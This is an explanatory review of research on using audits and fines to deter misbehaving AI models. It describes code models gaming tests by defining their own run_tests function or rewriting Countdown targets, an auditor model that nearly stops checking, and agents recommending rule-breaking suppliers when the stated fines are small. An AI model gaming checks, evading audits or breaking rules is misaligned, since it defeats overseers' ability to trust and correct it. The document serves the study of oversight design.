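Becker argued for rare audits because they cost less, so the improvement per audit matters as well as the total. Compared with training without audits, the win rate rose by about 0.0010 per thousand audits at a rate of 2%, 0.0028 at 5% and 0.0008 at 20%. Auditing 5% of rollouts therefore improved the win rate most per audit. Auditing 2% cost less but improved it little, and auditing 20% raised the judges' ratings barely more than auditing 5%.

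Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits. They audited an answer when the proxy's score exceeded that of a second proxy, from another model family, by more than a fixed amount. The win rate reached 0.731, the highest of any condition with partial audits. But the two proxies' scores diverged as the policy changed, so the share of audited answers rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%. The gain per thousand audits was 0.0026, about the same as for random audits at 5%. A policy may also adapt to a predictable audit rule.

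### When the auditor responds to incentives

Wang and colleagues fixed the audit rate in advance in all these runs, so it varied with the size of the fine only if they chose to vary it. Agarwal and colleagues consider an auditor that is also a model in training. Its audit rate depends on how much reward it gets for auditing, and a larger penalty for the solver can reduce the number of audits.

The solver, as before, gains Ω from a violation and loses r_A − r_M if an audit catches it. The auditor earns r_catch for catching a violation, loses r_fp if it audits a good answer, and pays r_audit for every audit. If the solver behaves well with probability q, the average return on an audit is

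(1 − q) · r_catch − q · r_fp − r_audit.

When this return is positive, the auditor does better by checking more often. When it is negative, the auditor does better by checking less. At equilibrium the return is zero, so the solver behaves well with probability

q* = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

The equilibrium audit rate, p* = Ω / (r_A − r_M), makes the solver's expected penalty equal to its gain from a violation.

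At equilibrium, the penalty for a violation affects only the audit rate p*. Suppose the gain from a violation is 1. If the penalty is 5, the auditor checks 20% of answers. If the designer raises the penalty to 50, the auditor checks only 2%. Penalties become rarer and more severe, but the expected penalty for a violation is still 1.

The larger penalty doesn't make violations less common at equilibrium. If the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 2 for auditing a good answer and loses another 1 for every audit, then q* is 9/12, so the solver violates 25% of the time whether the penalty is 5 or 50. To reduce violations, the designer has to change the auditor's incentives. For example, raising the reward for a catch from 10 to 22 would cut violations to 12.5%.

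Becker's authority can avoid this problem because it commits to an audit rate. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* proves that when the penalty rises, such an authority can reduce its audit rate in proportion, which preserves the same equilibria and saves money. That authority chooses to make fewer audits, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' auditor makes fewer because the solver's larger penalty would otherwise leave it with too few violations to catch.

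### Limits of the equilibrium argument

Game theorists have known this result for decades as a property of the inspection game, a model of offenders and inspectors who each respond to the other. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested it with 196 people. Some could steal money from one another, and others could inspect them. A thief gained 5 points per theft and, if caught, lost either 6 or 25. Inspectors gave up 5 points for each inspection and earned 10 for catching a thief.

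In theory, the heavier punishment should have reduced inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too. The heavier punishment thus reduced theft partly because inspectors didn't cut back as much as the theory predicts. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, also found that people learn slowly in such games, so a short experiment may measure their behavior before they reach an equilibrium.

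When both sides learn, they may never settle into an equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models offenders and inspectors who copy more successful members of their own group. In very large populations, crime and inspections rise and fall in a cycle. When crime is rare, inspectors gain too little from inspecting and stop, which makes crime profitable again.

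In smaller populations, chance can end the cycle by eliminating one kind of behaviour. Very large penalties then made crime more likely to die out, except when inspectors were extremely scarce compared with citizens. These dynamics depend on people copying one another, so they don't apply directly to a pair of language models, but they show that the equilibrium alone is a poor guide to how behaviour changes before reaching it.

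### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues argue that a designer should therefore keep adjusting the rewards as both models learn. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model on programming problems, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver could write a program or decline to answer. The auditor could write one test meant to expose a bug, or decline to check. After each round, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round, favouring those that had recently produced the best results on new problems.

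With adjusted rewards, the share of the solver's outputs that were incorrect programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% over 80 rounds. The final shares were 59.8% and 60.8% with two sets of fixed rewards, and 62.2% when the solver was trained alone. Adjusting the rewards thus led to 52% fewer incorrect programs than the best alternative.

Part of this improvement came from the solver declining to answer more often, but it tended to decline problems it would have failed. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to attempt every problem, its programs failed on 86% of the problems it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems. On a separate set of recent problems, 57% of its outputs were incorrect programs, compared with 84% after training with the simpler of the two fixed sets of rewards, but it also solved fewer problems. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may account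 for some of the differences.

The experiment doesn't test whether larger penalties reduce auditing. The controller could choose a penalty of 0.4, 1 or 1.8 for an error the auditor caught, but the options with the smallest and largest penalties also changed the reward for errors the auditor missed. At the end of training, the controller's estimates of the values of these two options were close, at 0.278 for the smallest penalty and 0.263 for the largest.

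Fines can't deter violations without audits, and in one run auditing nearly stopped. Under a fixed set of rewards, the auditor was declining to check 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues say the solver had improved so much that the auditor had too little reason to keep checking. But about 60% of that solver's outputs on new problems were still incorrect programs at the end of training, so a shortage of errors can't be the whole explanation. The rewards may also have made checking too risky. A catch scored 1, a false alarm −1 and an unusable test −2, so an auditor that often wrote bad tests would have done better by declining.

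To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a random share of the answers that the auditor doesn't flag to a more reliable judge. If the judge finds an error, both the solver and the auditor can lose reward. The solver then always faces some chance of a check, and the auditor can't avoid losses by not flagging answers. Agarwal and colleagues haven't yet tested this proposal in training. If such reviews are rare, each one must count heavily in any estimate of overall quality, which makes the estimate noisy.

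## Audits of code-writing models that cheat on tests

In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, every answer in a run had the same chance of an audit. In another experiment from October 2026, Li and colleagues limited the number of audits in each training run and varied which rollouts they checked and what reward a caught hack received. In most runs, they audited between 10% and 40% of the rollouts that passed a basic test, a higher rate than Wang and colleagues used.

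### Two tasks with a loophole

One task uses programming problems from the website LeetCode. A program can supply its own fake tests by defining a function named run_tests, which the grader then runs. *Steering RL Training*, which describes the origin of this setting, reports that a model with 4 billion parameters almost never did this at first but discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps.

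In the other task, from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model has to combine some numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, for example, it could answer 3 × 7 + 5. The model writes its answer into a file that also states the puzzle, so it can cheat by writing 3 + 5 + 7 and changing the target to 15. When Khalifa and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on this task, all the hacks they identified changed the target.

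Each task has a weak check, which the model can pass by cheating, and a strong check, which Li and colleagues treat as reliable. The strong check runs the real tests on a LeetCode program, or compares a Countdown answer with the original numbers and target. A hack is a rollout that passes the weak check and fails the strong one. Passing the weak check earns a reward of a (3.5 in LeetCode and 1.2 in Countdown-Code), and a well-formed answer that fails it earns b (0.5 in LeetCode and 0.2 in Countdown-Code).

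Li and colleagues first trained the models without audits until about a quarter of their rollouts were hacks. They then trained each for 40 more steps under different audit schemes. "Late hacking" below means the share of rollouts in the last ten steps that were hacks.

### Which rollouts to audit

In the main LeetCode comparison, the audit budget covered a third of the rollouts that passed the weak check, and a caught hack received a reward of −2.5 instead of 3.5, a fine of 6. Li and colleagues used this budget in three ways: auditing individual rollouts at random, auditing whole groups of rollouts for the same problem at random, and auditing whole groups in order, starting with those that had the fewest passing rollouts.

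| Audits | Late hacking in each run | Average audits per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0 |
| Random rollouts | 46%, 50%, 56% | about 2,650 |
| Random groups | 36%, 52%, 45% | about 2,580 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.1%, 0%, 0.2% | about 1,350 |

Targeted audits, which checked the groups with the fewest passes, removed hacking within about ten steps. They also used about half as many audits, because the budget was a share of passing rollouts and fewer rollouts passed once hacking stopped. On new problems, hacks made up 49% to 62% of responses after random group audits, compared with at most 0.3% after targeted audits. In Countdown-Code, the late hacking rate was 50% in a single run with random group audits, compared with 0.1% with targeted audits.

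With these rewards, hacking has the higher average return unless audits catch more than half of all hacks, so Becker's risk-neutral offender would have kept hacking too. The failure of random audits here therefore isn't evidence that the policy underweighted the fine. We still need to explain why the same fine worked with fewer audits when those audits went to particular groups.

The reason is that the algorithm compares each rollout with the others for the same problem, its siblings. In a group of K rollouts where k pass, all the passing rollouts earn a and all the rest earn b, the normalised advantage of an uncaught hack is

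A = √[(K − 1)(K − k) / (K · k)].

For the groups of 16 in the LeetCode runs, this gives the following values.

| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of each uncaught hack |
|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 |
| 4 | +1.68 |
| 8 | +0.97 |
| 12 | +0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

A hack that is the only pass in its group therefore gets almost seven times as strong a push as a hack in a group with twelve passes. If an audit reverses that push, auditing the lone hack also has almost seven times the effect. When all 16 rollouts pass, a hack gains no advantage over the other rollouts. Li and colleagues prove that auditing the groups with the fewest passes first leaves the smallest total advantage on hacks, among schemes that choose whole groups by their number of passes and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that the value of an audit never rises with the number of passes.

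Targeted audits also found hacks more often. During the first five steps, when the models were still similar, 55% to 63% of targeted audits found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of audits of random groups. This may be because few honest solutions pass on hard problems, so hacks make up a larger share of the passes.

Someone who knew the audit rule could still have hacked safely on easy problems, where many rollouts pass and audits are rare. The policy didn't do this. In the last ten steps of the targeted runs, fewer than 0.4% of its programs defined their own tests on any problem. The Czech drivers similarly stopped even the minor speeding that the police never fined. The policy probably avoided hacking on easy problems because the same weights produce the trick on hard and easy problems, so discouraging it on one also discourages it on the other. The incentive to hack was also weaker on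 easy problems, because an honest program often earned the same reward.

### How large the fine has to be

A natural choice is to give a caught hack the failure reward b, since the program did fail. Li and colleagues compared this with the reflected value 2b − a, which is as far below b as the pass reward a is above it. In LeetCode, a is 3.5 and b is 0.5, so the reflected value is −2.5.

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are hacks and the other 12 are honest failures. The table shows the rewards and centred advantages in two cases: when audits catch none of the hacks and when they catch all of them.

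| | Reward of a hack | Group mean | Advantage of a hack | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 3.5 | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Caught, failure reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Caught, reflected value | −2.5 | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

The failure reward removes the push towards hacking but doesn't push against it, because all 16 rollouts now score the same. The reflected value creates an equal push away from hacking. This difference matters when audits are incomplete, because training still reinforces uncaught hacks in other groups, and an audited group that contributes nothing can't offset them.

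The reward given to caught hacks made a large difference in training. When Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step and gave caught hacks the failure reward, late hacking was 46%, no better than the 42% from auditing eight random groups. When they gave caught hacks the reflected value instead, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes reduced late hacking to 0.04%. Each figure comes from one run.

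Checking every passing rollout didn't reliably eliminate hacking when the penalty was only the failure reward. Late hacking was 21%, 1% and 8% in three runs, compared with zero in all three runs that used the reflected value. Becker's model offers a reason. The failure reward amounts to a fine of 3, which equals the gain from hacking, so even certain detection leaves a risk-neutral offender indifferent between a hack and an honest failure. Hacking probably still fell because some groups contained correct solutions, and a hack that earns 0.5 scores below average in those groups.

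If caught hacks receive the same reward as honest failures, hacking earns more on average than failing honestly whenever some hacks escape. *Steering RL Training* describes a run in which a simulated monitor was right 90% of the time and caught hacks received 0.5. A hack then earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure, and the run ended with a high rate of hacking. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.10, but it would also have taken more reward from honest programs that the monitor wrongly flagged.

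Some training systems treat hacks as ordinary failures. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) gives confirmed hacks and failed attempts the same reward of zero. A hack that escapes notice would still keep its full reward.

### Fewer audits with a heavier fine

To test whether larger fines could replace audits, Li and colleagues reduced the audit budget on LeetCode and, in one run, lowered the reward for a caught hack from −2.5 to −11.5, which corresponds to a fine of 15. All the runs below audited the groups with the fewest passes first.

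| Share of passing rollouts audited | Fine | Share × fine | Late hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 6 | 2.0 | 0.1%, 0%, 0.2% |
| 20% | 6 | 1.2 | 0.1%, 0.3% |
| 10% | 6 | 0.6 | 40%, 45% |
| 10% | 15 | 1.5 | 8% |

The heavier fine kept hacking low only briefly. Hacks made up 2.0% of rollouts around steps 16 to 20 and 10.2% in steps 36 to 40. When Li and colleagues continued the run with a fresh optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, hacking reached 44.9% within ten steps. Auditing 20% with the ordinary fine worked in both runs, even though its average expected fine was slightly lower. The share in the table is only a rough guide to a hack's chance of detection, because targeted audits find more hacks than random audits do.

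The update rule is enough to explain much of why certainty appears to beat severity here. The LeetCode runs used group normalisation, which caps the size of a fined rollout's advantage. In an audited group that contains only hacks and honest failures, any fine above 3 produces practically the same normalised advantages, so raising the fine from 6 to 15 has practically no effect. Consistent with this, a fine of 3.75 instead of 6 at the 33% budget still suppressed hacking, though only one run tested this.

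A larger fine does have some effect in groups that also contain correct solutions. In a group of 16 with four caught hacks, two correct programs and ten honest failures, raising the fine from 6 to 15 lowers each hack's normalised advantage from −1.41 to −1.65, close to the lowest value that four equally fined hacks can reach, −1.68. It also lowers the advantage of a correct program from +1.82 to +0.99. The larger fine therefore discourages hacking slightly more but makes correct programs stand out less from honest failures.

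Li and colleagues also multiplied the change that each audit made to a group's advantages by 3.1. They did this after normalisation, where the cap no longer applied. At a budget of 10%, late hacking fell to 0.04%, with a third as many audits as the 33% budget had needed. Stronger punishment could therefore replace more frequent audits once normalisation no longer removed the extra strength. This is a single run, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the policy simply ignored rare penalties.

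In two further runs, Li and colleagues audited random groups with probability 0.4 and fined each caught hack 15. The expected fine was therefore 6, twice the gain from hacking. Under Becker's model, this should stop hacking, but it persisted in both runs. When a group contains only hacks and failures, normalisation makes an audited group push against hacking exactly as strongly as an unaudited group pushes towards it. Because 60% of groups were unaudited, the net push was towards hacking.

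Auditing individual rollouts at the same rate worked much better than auditing random groups, although hacking rose again to 14% in one of the two runs. If a group contains eight hacks and audits catch each with probability 0.4, all eight go uncaught less than 2% of the time. Almost every such group therefore includes a large fine, which also shrinks the positive advantages of any uncaught hacks. With the ordinary fine of 6 and a one-third audit rate, however, auditing individual rollouts failed as badly as auditing random groups.

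### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting divides the fine by the audit rate p, as in Becker's bargain. Using the rewards above, a caught hack receives

a + (c − a)/p,

where c is the reward it would receive under a full audit. Li and colleagues applied this in Countdown-Code with random audits of 28% of passing rollouts. The target was c = −0.8, so the ordinary fine was 2. Dividing it by 0.28 gives 7.14, and a caught hack received 1.2 − 7.14 = −5.94. An expected fine of 2 is twice the gain from hacking in this task.

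Enlarging the fine suppressed hacking when Li and colleagues left out group normalisation. Late hacking was below 1% in all three runs. With normalisation, which removes most of the effect of the enlarged fine, late hacking was 19% in the one run they tried.

On new puzzles, models from the successful runs were 6.1, 11.8 and 7.3 percentage points less accurate than models trained with targeted audits and the ordinary fine. The lack of normalisation can't explain this, because models trained with targeted audits but without normalisation were even further ahead in the two runs tested. Unfinished answers weren't the main reason either. When Li and colleagues let the models continue answers that had reached the length limit, only 9 of 1,779 became correct.

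They attribute the loss to noise that random audits with enlarged fines add to the updates. They found better support for this explanation by testing a correction from Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), in the blog post *Audit the Group, Not the Patch*.

### Sakib and colleagues' correction

Sakib and colleagues studied how to estimate the results of a full test suite from a limited number of audits. According to Li and colleagues, Sakib's team measured how noisy different estimates were on recorded attempts by coding agents, without training a model. The team's correction divides the change in an audited group's normalised advantages by the audit probability q, and it matches a full audit on average.

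If a full audit would change an advantage by D, the corrected advantage has a standard deviation of

|D| · √[(1 − q)/q].

At an audit rate of 28%, the standard deviation is 1.6 times the change itself. At 2% it would be seven times the change.

In LeetCode, this correction suppressed hacking in two of three runs. In the third, the late hacking rate was 3.4%. Accuracy on new problems was about the same as with targeted audits, but it changed little even when hacking was widespread, so this comparison could easily fail to detect harm from the correction. In Countdown-Code, late hacking rates were between 0.4% and 2.2%, and accuracy on new puzzles was 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with targeted audits.

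A full audit has the same average effect on a given batch as this correction but doesn't choose groups at random. In all three runs, the accuracy of models trained with full audits stayed within about two points of that of models trained with targeted audits, which suggests that the average effect wasn't what damaged accuracy under the correction. When Li and colleagues changed the correction so that groups with fewer passes were more likely to be audited, accuracy rose by 6.8 points with about the same amount of auditing, although they tried this only once.

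Targeted audits with the ordinary fine avoid this noise but introduce some bias. They rarely check groups with many passes, so their results differ from a full audit's even on average. In Countdown-Code, they still achieved similar accuracy with 28% as many audits. Sakib and colleagues instead recommended favouring groups with more passes, because that made their estimates less noisy. They were estimating a full audit's results on fixed attempts, whereas Li and colleagues wanted to change what a policy did next.

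### When partial audits are enough

Neither approach shows in general how many audits a training run needs. Moya and colleagues derive a condition for the correction that they added to each update in their digit task. Let g be the direction in which ordinary training moves the weights and h the direction that makes hacks more likely. The correction uses only the part of h at right angles to g, written h⊥. With full audits and a correction of strength λ, the probability of a hack changes at the rate

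h · g − λ‖h⊥‖².

Here h · g is the pressure from ordinary training, and the other term is the effect of the correction. Hacks become less likely only if that effect is larger than the pressure. For instance, if the pressure is 0.02 and ‖h⊥‖² is 0.10, λ must exceed 0.2.

With partial audits, the correction comes only from the audited hacks. Its effect becomes λ(h⊥ · k⊥), where k is the direction that makes them more likely. If the overlap h⊥ · k⊥ is 0.05 instead of 0.10, λ must exceed 0.4. Partial audits can be enough if discouraging the audited hacks also discourages the others and the correction is strong enough to overcome the pressure. If the overlap is zero or negative, a stronger correction doesn't help.

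This roughly fits the LeetCode results. Targeted audits mostly checked hard problems, but nearly all the hacks used the same trick, so the overlap was probably large. On this reading, the ordinary correction was too weak at a budget of 10% and strong enough at 20%. But Li and colleagues didn't measure the quantities in the condition, and their method changes rewards instead of adding a separate correction.

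The pressure towards hacking can also grow as hacks become more common. Moya and colleagues give a simple example with one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, in which each answer has its own adjustable score. If their probabilities are p_G, p_H and p_N, ordinary training changes the logarithm of the ratio p_H/p_G at the rate

p_N · (p_H − p_G).

Whichever is more common, hacks or correct answers, increases its lead over the other. Starting with hacks at 30% and correct answers at 20% therefore leads to more hacking, and swapping those rates leads to less. Kleiman's model of crime has a similar tipping point, but his arises because enforcers run out of punishments.

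When audits begin could matter for the same reason. With a 20% budget, targeted audits almost eliminated hacking when they began at step 80 of the original LeetCode training. In a test that began at step 120, they left late hacking at 31%. In other runs, Li and colleagues saw hacking spread to groups with many passes as it became more common, and targeted audits reach those groups last.

A similar share of audits can also give very different results in different tasks. Moya and colleagues succeeded in their digit task while auditing a quarter of accepted answers. When Li and colleagues tried an adapted version of the method in Countdown-Code with 28% audited, late hacking reached 65%. Removing the right-angle restriction reduced it to 15%. This result doesn't refute the theory, because they had to adapt the method after the original made the policy collapse within one step there. The policy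 may have changed too quickly, or random audits may have estimated h too poorly. Moya and colleagues warn that dividing by a small audit probability can make a single correction point the wrong way.

### Longer runs and less reliable checks

A habit can survive an audit if the strong check doesn't detect it. In LeetCode, the strong check counts a response that defines its own tests as a hack only if the program fails to solve the problem. After random group audits, 84% to 95% of late responses defined their own tests, but only 36% to 52% counted as hacks. Most of the others solved the problem and kept their full reward, which reinforced the habit. On the hardest third of new problems, 32% of responses were hacks, compared with 2% on the easiest third, although more than 90% of responses in both groups tried to replace the tests.

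The reflected fine removed this habit along with the hacks when audits were complete or well targeted. But if a strong check missed some wrong programs, they would earn the same reward as correct ones, and training could push the policy towards those errors. Li and colleagues didn't test this. They could also run their strong checks on every rollout, which let them measure the true hack rate. This means that none of their experiments involved the shortage of audits that the method is meant for.

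The models had only 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the 40-step runs may have been too short to show whether hacking would return. The heavier fine looked successful at step 20 but had clearly failed by the end of the continuation. Audits were also far more frequent than one in a thousand, or even the one in fifty that Wang and colleagues tested. At such low rates, inverse-probability weighting would add much more noise, and a targeted budget might cover only a few groups at each step.

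## Language models that learn from a history of outcomes in the prompt

In training experiments such as the one by Wang and colleagues, a fine affects a model's behaviour by changing its weights. After a company deploys a model, the weights usually stay fixed, but the model can still respond to past outcomes if they appear in its prompt, the text it reads before each answer. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, if the prompt lists the outcomes of twenty past tasks, including one fine, the model uses that list to choose what to do next, and the result becomes the twenty-first entry.

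A fine recorded in the prompt affects the model's next choice without a training update, so normalisation and clipping can't cap its effect. If someone deletes the fine from the prompt, a model with fixed weights behaves as if it never happened. The model can still fail to respond to a rare penalty, either because its history contains none or because it gives too little weight to the ones it reads about.

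Legal scholars argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that competent AI agents will respond to liability and punishment if these penalties affect the agents' goals and the agents learn about them while operating. Experiments with gambles suggest that how agents respond depends heavily on how they learn about the penalties.

### One hundred choices with every loss in view

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave language models and people the same repeated choices. Each participant chose between two options 100 times without knowing the odds. After every choice, they saw what both options had paid. In two of the tasks, one option always paid 0 and the other was a gamble with a rare large outcome. The table shows how often participants took the gamble.

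| Gamble | Average payoff | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1, but loses 10 one time in ten | −0.1 | 71% | 74% to 90% |
| Loses 1, but pays 10 one time in ten | +0.1 | 28% | 14% to 49% |

Both groups took the gamble with the rare loss, although it was the worse choice, and mostly avoided the gamble with the rare gain, although it was the better choice. As in Barron and Erev's 2003 study, this pattern suggests underweighting rather than a taste for risk. Lack of exposure can't explain it either, because the rare outcome came up about ten times in 100 trials and everyone saw it whichever option they chose.

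The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024 and chosen partly for their low cost. They had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing first. Newer models that reason at length before answering might do much better, but there seems to be no direct replication with them.

### Choosing by the last outcome

People and models had similar averages but reacted differently to the loss of 10. The models seldom took the gamble immediately after the loss, but by the second trial they took it almost as often as if the loss had never happened. People reacted less sharply at first, taking the gamble 67% of the time right after losing 10 on it, compared with 78% right after gaining 1. Their later choices showed the wavy recency effect, with caution peaking long after the loss.

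Horowitz and Plonsky measured how often people and models chose the option that had paid more in the previous round. Across four tasks, people did so in 67% of their choices and the models in 78% to 91%, depending on the model and the format of the history.

A participant who followed this rule would be relying on a small sample of just one outcome, and so would take the gamble with the rare loss about 90% of the time. GPT-4o mini took that gamble exactly 90% of the time when each prompt contained the full history, and 98% of its choices in that task matched the rule.

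When GPT-4o mini saw its history as an ordinary chat, it took the gamble with the rare gain 49% of the time. 92% of its choices fitted a rule of staying with an option after a positive payoff and switching after anything else, and this rule explains the result better than very mild underweighting does. In that task, the safe option never pays anything positive and the gamble rarely does, so a participant following the rule switches back and forth and takes the gamble about 53% of the time, without weighing the rare gain at all.

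Forgetting is a poor explanation for the models' behaviour. In one format, every prompt listed all the earlier choices and what each option had paid, so a model could have compared the averages. In the task with the rare loss, the models chose the option with the better average so far only 56% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash could use a longer record in an easier task, where one option paid 8 whenever the other paid 6 and both paid 0 otherwise. With the full list, it chose the better option 96% of the time.

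Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that this may happen because language models predict the next word, and in ordinary conversation the latest sentence is usually a better guide to that word than one from fifteen sentences earlier. They didn't test this explanation, and requiring the models to answer with one letter may also have contributed.

Rare fines would barely deter an agent that looks only at the last outcome. If audits catch one violation in 20, the agent would break the rule 95% of the time, compared with 77% for the person in the earlier example who recalls five outcomes. Each fine, whatever its size, would make the agent comply only once.

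But this assumes that the agent always finds out what the violation would have earned, as the models in this experiment did. A deployed agent that obeys usually doesn't learn whether it would have escaped an audit. If it compares the latest result it has for each option, a single fine could keep it obedient until the fine drops out of its prompt, as in the hot stove effect. Relying on the latest results could therefore make an agent almost impossible to deter or far too cautious, depending on whether it sees the results of options it didn't choose.

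### The same odds as a description or a history

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 newer language models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses. In the loss version of one pair, the choice was between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. The prompt either stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. The models read the lists and chose once, so they were not learning from their own choices.

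Ge and colleagues then correlated each model's choices with those of an agent that always maximises its average payoff. A correlation of 1 means that the two rose and fell together perfectly across the questions. Among the leading models, the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations between 0.86 and 1, while the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were all below 0.5. The correlation for people was 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend not to maximise their average payoff.

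Every leading model moved away from maximising when the prompt gave a history of outcomes instead of the stated odds. The shift was moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones, which did even worse when the history had 20 payoffs instead of 100. People, by contrast, came closer to maximising when they saw a history.

Reasoning ability doesn't guarantee that a model will use a history of outcomes well. Nearly all the open-weight models shifted sharply, including those trained for reasoning, but versions trained for mathematical reasoning stayed closer to maximising than the conversational versions.

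These shifts don't show that the models underweight rare events. To measure how each model weighted probabilities, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to its choices. In their formula, a weighting value of 1 means no distortion, a value below 1 means the model overweights small probabilities, and a value above 1 means it underweights them. They also fitted a second version of the formula as a check.

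| Model | Stated odds | History | History, second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 2.10 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 2.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The first formula gives no sign that any of these models underweights small probabilities in a history, but the second suggests that Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat strongly underweight them. Neither formula fits the conversational models' choices from histories well, and Ge and colleagues advise caution about the exact values.

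The evidence is clearer that the conversational models became more erratic. Another fitted value measures how reliably a model picks the option it seems to prefer, with 0 meaning that it is equally likely to pick either one. When the models read histories, this value fell in all four for gains (from 181 to 11 in DeepSeek-Chat, for example) and in three of the four for losses. The order of the two options also strongly influenced these models, although order carries no information about the odds. Erratic choices would weaken the effect of a penalty even if a model gave it the correct weight on average.

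The rarest outcome in these gambles had a probability of 10%, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would treat a fine that comes once in a thousand tasks.

### Stating the audit rate or leaving the agent to infer it

Suppose a deployed agent faces a policy from an earlier example, in which a shortcut saves 1, an audit catches one shortcut in 20, and the fine is 40. If the prompt states these figures, a model like GPT-5.1 should easily work out that the average fine per shortcut exceeds the saving.

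An agent that has to infer the risk from a record of past shortcuts may misjudge it even if its arithmetic is perfect. A record of 20 shortcuts contains no fine 36% of the time, and an agent that averaged such a record would conclude that shortcuts are never fined. A record of 100 shortcuts contains no fine less than 1% of the time, but if audits catch only one shortcut in 1,000, most records of that length contain no fine.

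Stating the rate or supplying a longer record should therefore solve most of the problem for a model that averages well. A company that runs many copies of a model could combine their records, which individual people can rarely do. If 1,000 copies each took 100 shortcuts, the combined record would contain about 100 fines even at a rate of one fine per 1,000 shortcuts. A longer list may do little for a model that reacts mainly to the last entry. Such a model might respond better to a one-line summary, such as "100 fines in 100,000 shortcuts", which turns the history into a description. Nobody seems to have tested this with penalties.

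Little evidence exists about how language-model agents respond to penalties they meet through repeated play. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players contribute tokens to a common pool and can pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered those of language-model agents by between 0.25 and 2.32. The agents may not have ignored the penalties, though, because larger contributors often received more punishment, which gave them little reason to contribute.

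### Stated audits and fines

The experiment in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) comes closest to testing stated audit policies. Twelve language models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and recommended a supplier of printer toner. An environmental regulation covered the purchase. The cheapest supplier with the environmental certificate charged $5,200 and the cheapest without it charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

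The prompt either left out enforcement or described one of three policies: an audit was "unlikely but possible" with a fine of $2,400, "possible" with a fine of $4,800, or "likely" with a fine of $7,200. Okamoto and colleagues also varied the wording of the rule. The table gives the average share of compliant recommendations across the 12 models, calculated from the published rates.

| Wording of the rule | No enforcement mentioned | Unlikely, $2,400 | Possible, $4,800 | Likely, $7,200 |
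|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law requires certified suppliers | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| A law covers such purchases | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Compliance is optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

Mentioning a small, unlikely fine reduced average compliance under the first two wordings, but the effect varied widely between models. When the law required certified suppliers, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, while GPT-OSS-120B's stayed at 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop with a study of day-care centres, where more parents collected their children late after a fine was introduced, apparently because they saw it as a price. When the prompt called compliance optional, even the small fine increased compliance, as we would expect if there was no sense of obligation for the fine to displace.

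The drop isn't evidence that models underweight unlikely audits, because the small fine equals the saving. A company that broke the rule would lose nothing overall even if it were certain to be fined. Okamoto and colleagues treat "unlikely" as a probability of about 20%, which makes the expected fine $480. A model that weighed the audit risk correctly and minimized expected cost would therefore recommend the cheaper supplier. Stating the audit rate can weaken deterrence when the true expected fine is too low.

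News about another office also had a large effect, even though the prompt described the odds. With the small fine and the neutral wording, average compliance was 45%. It rose to 80% when the user mentioned that the Austin office had just paid a fine for a similar order, and fell to 30% when the user said that the office had bought from an uncertified supplier without an audit. This response to a single report resembles the sensitivity to single outcomes that Horowitz and Plonsky found.

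However, the message about the fine gave the amount as $4,800, twice the figure in the regulation, and added that the legal department wanted staff to keep it in mind. The message may have worked as a correction or an instruction. Compliance also rose to 71% after news that the Austin office had used a certified supplier and passed an audit, so it could rise without a message about a penalty.

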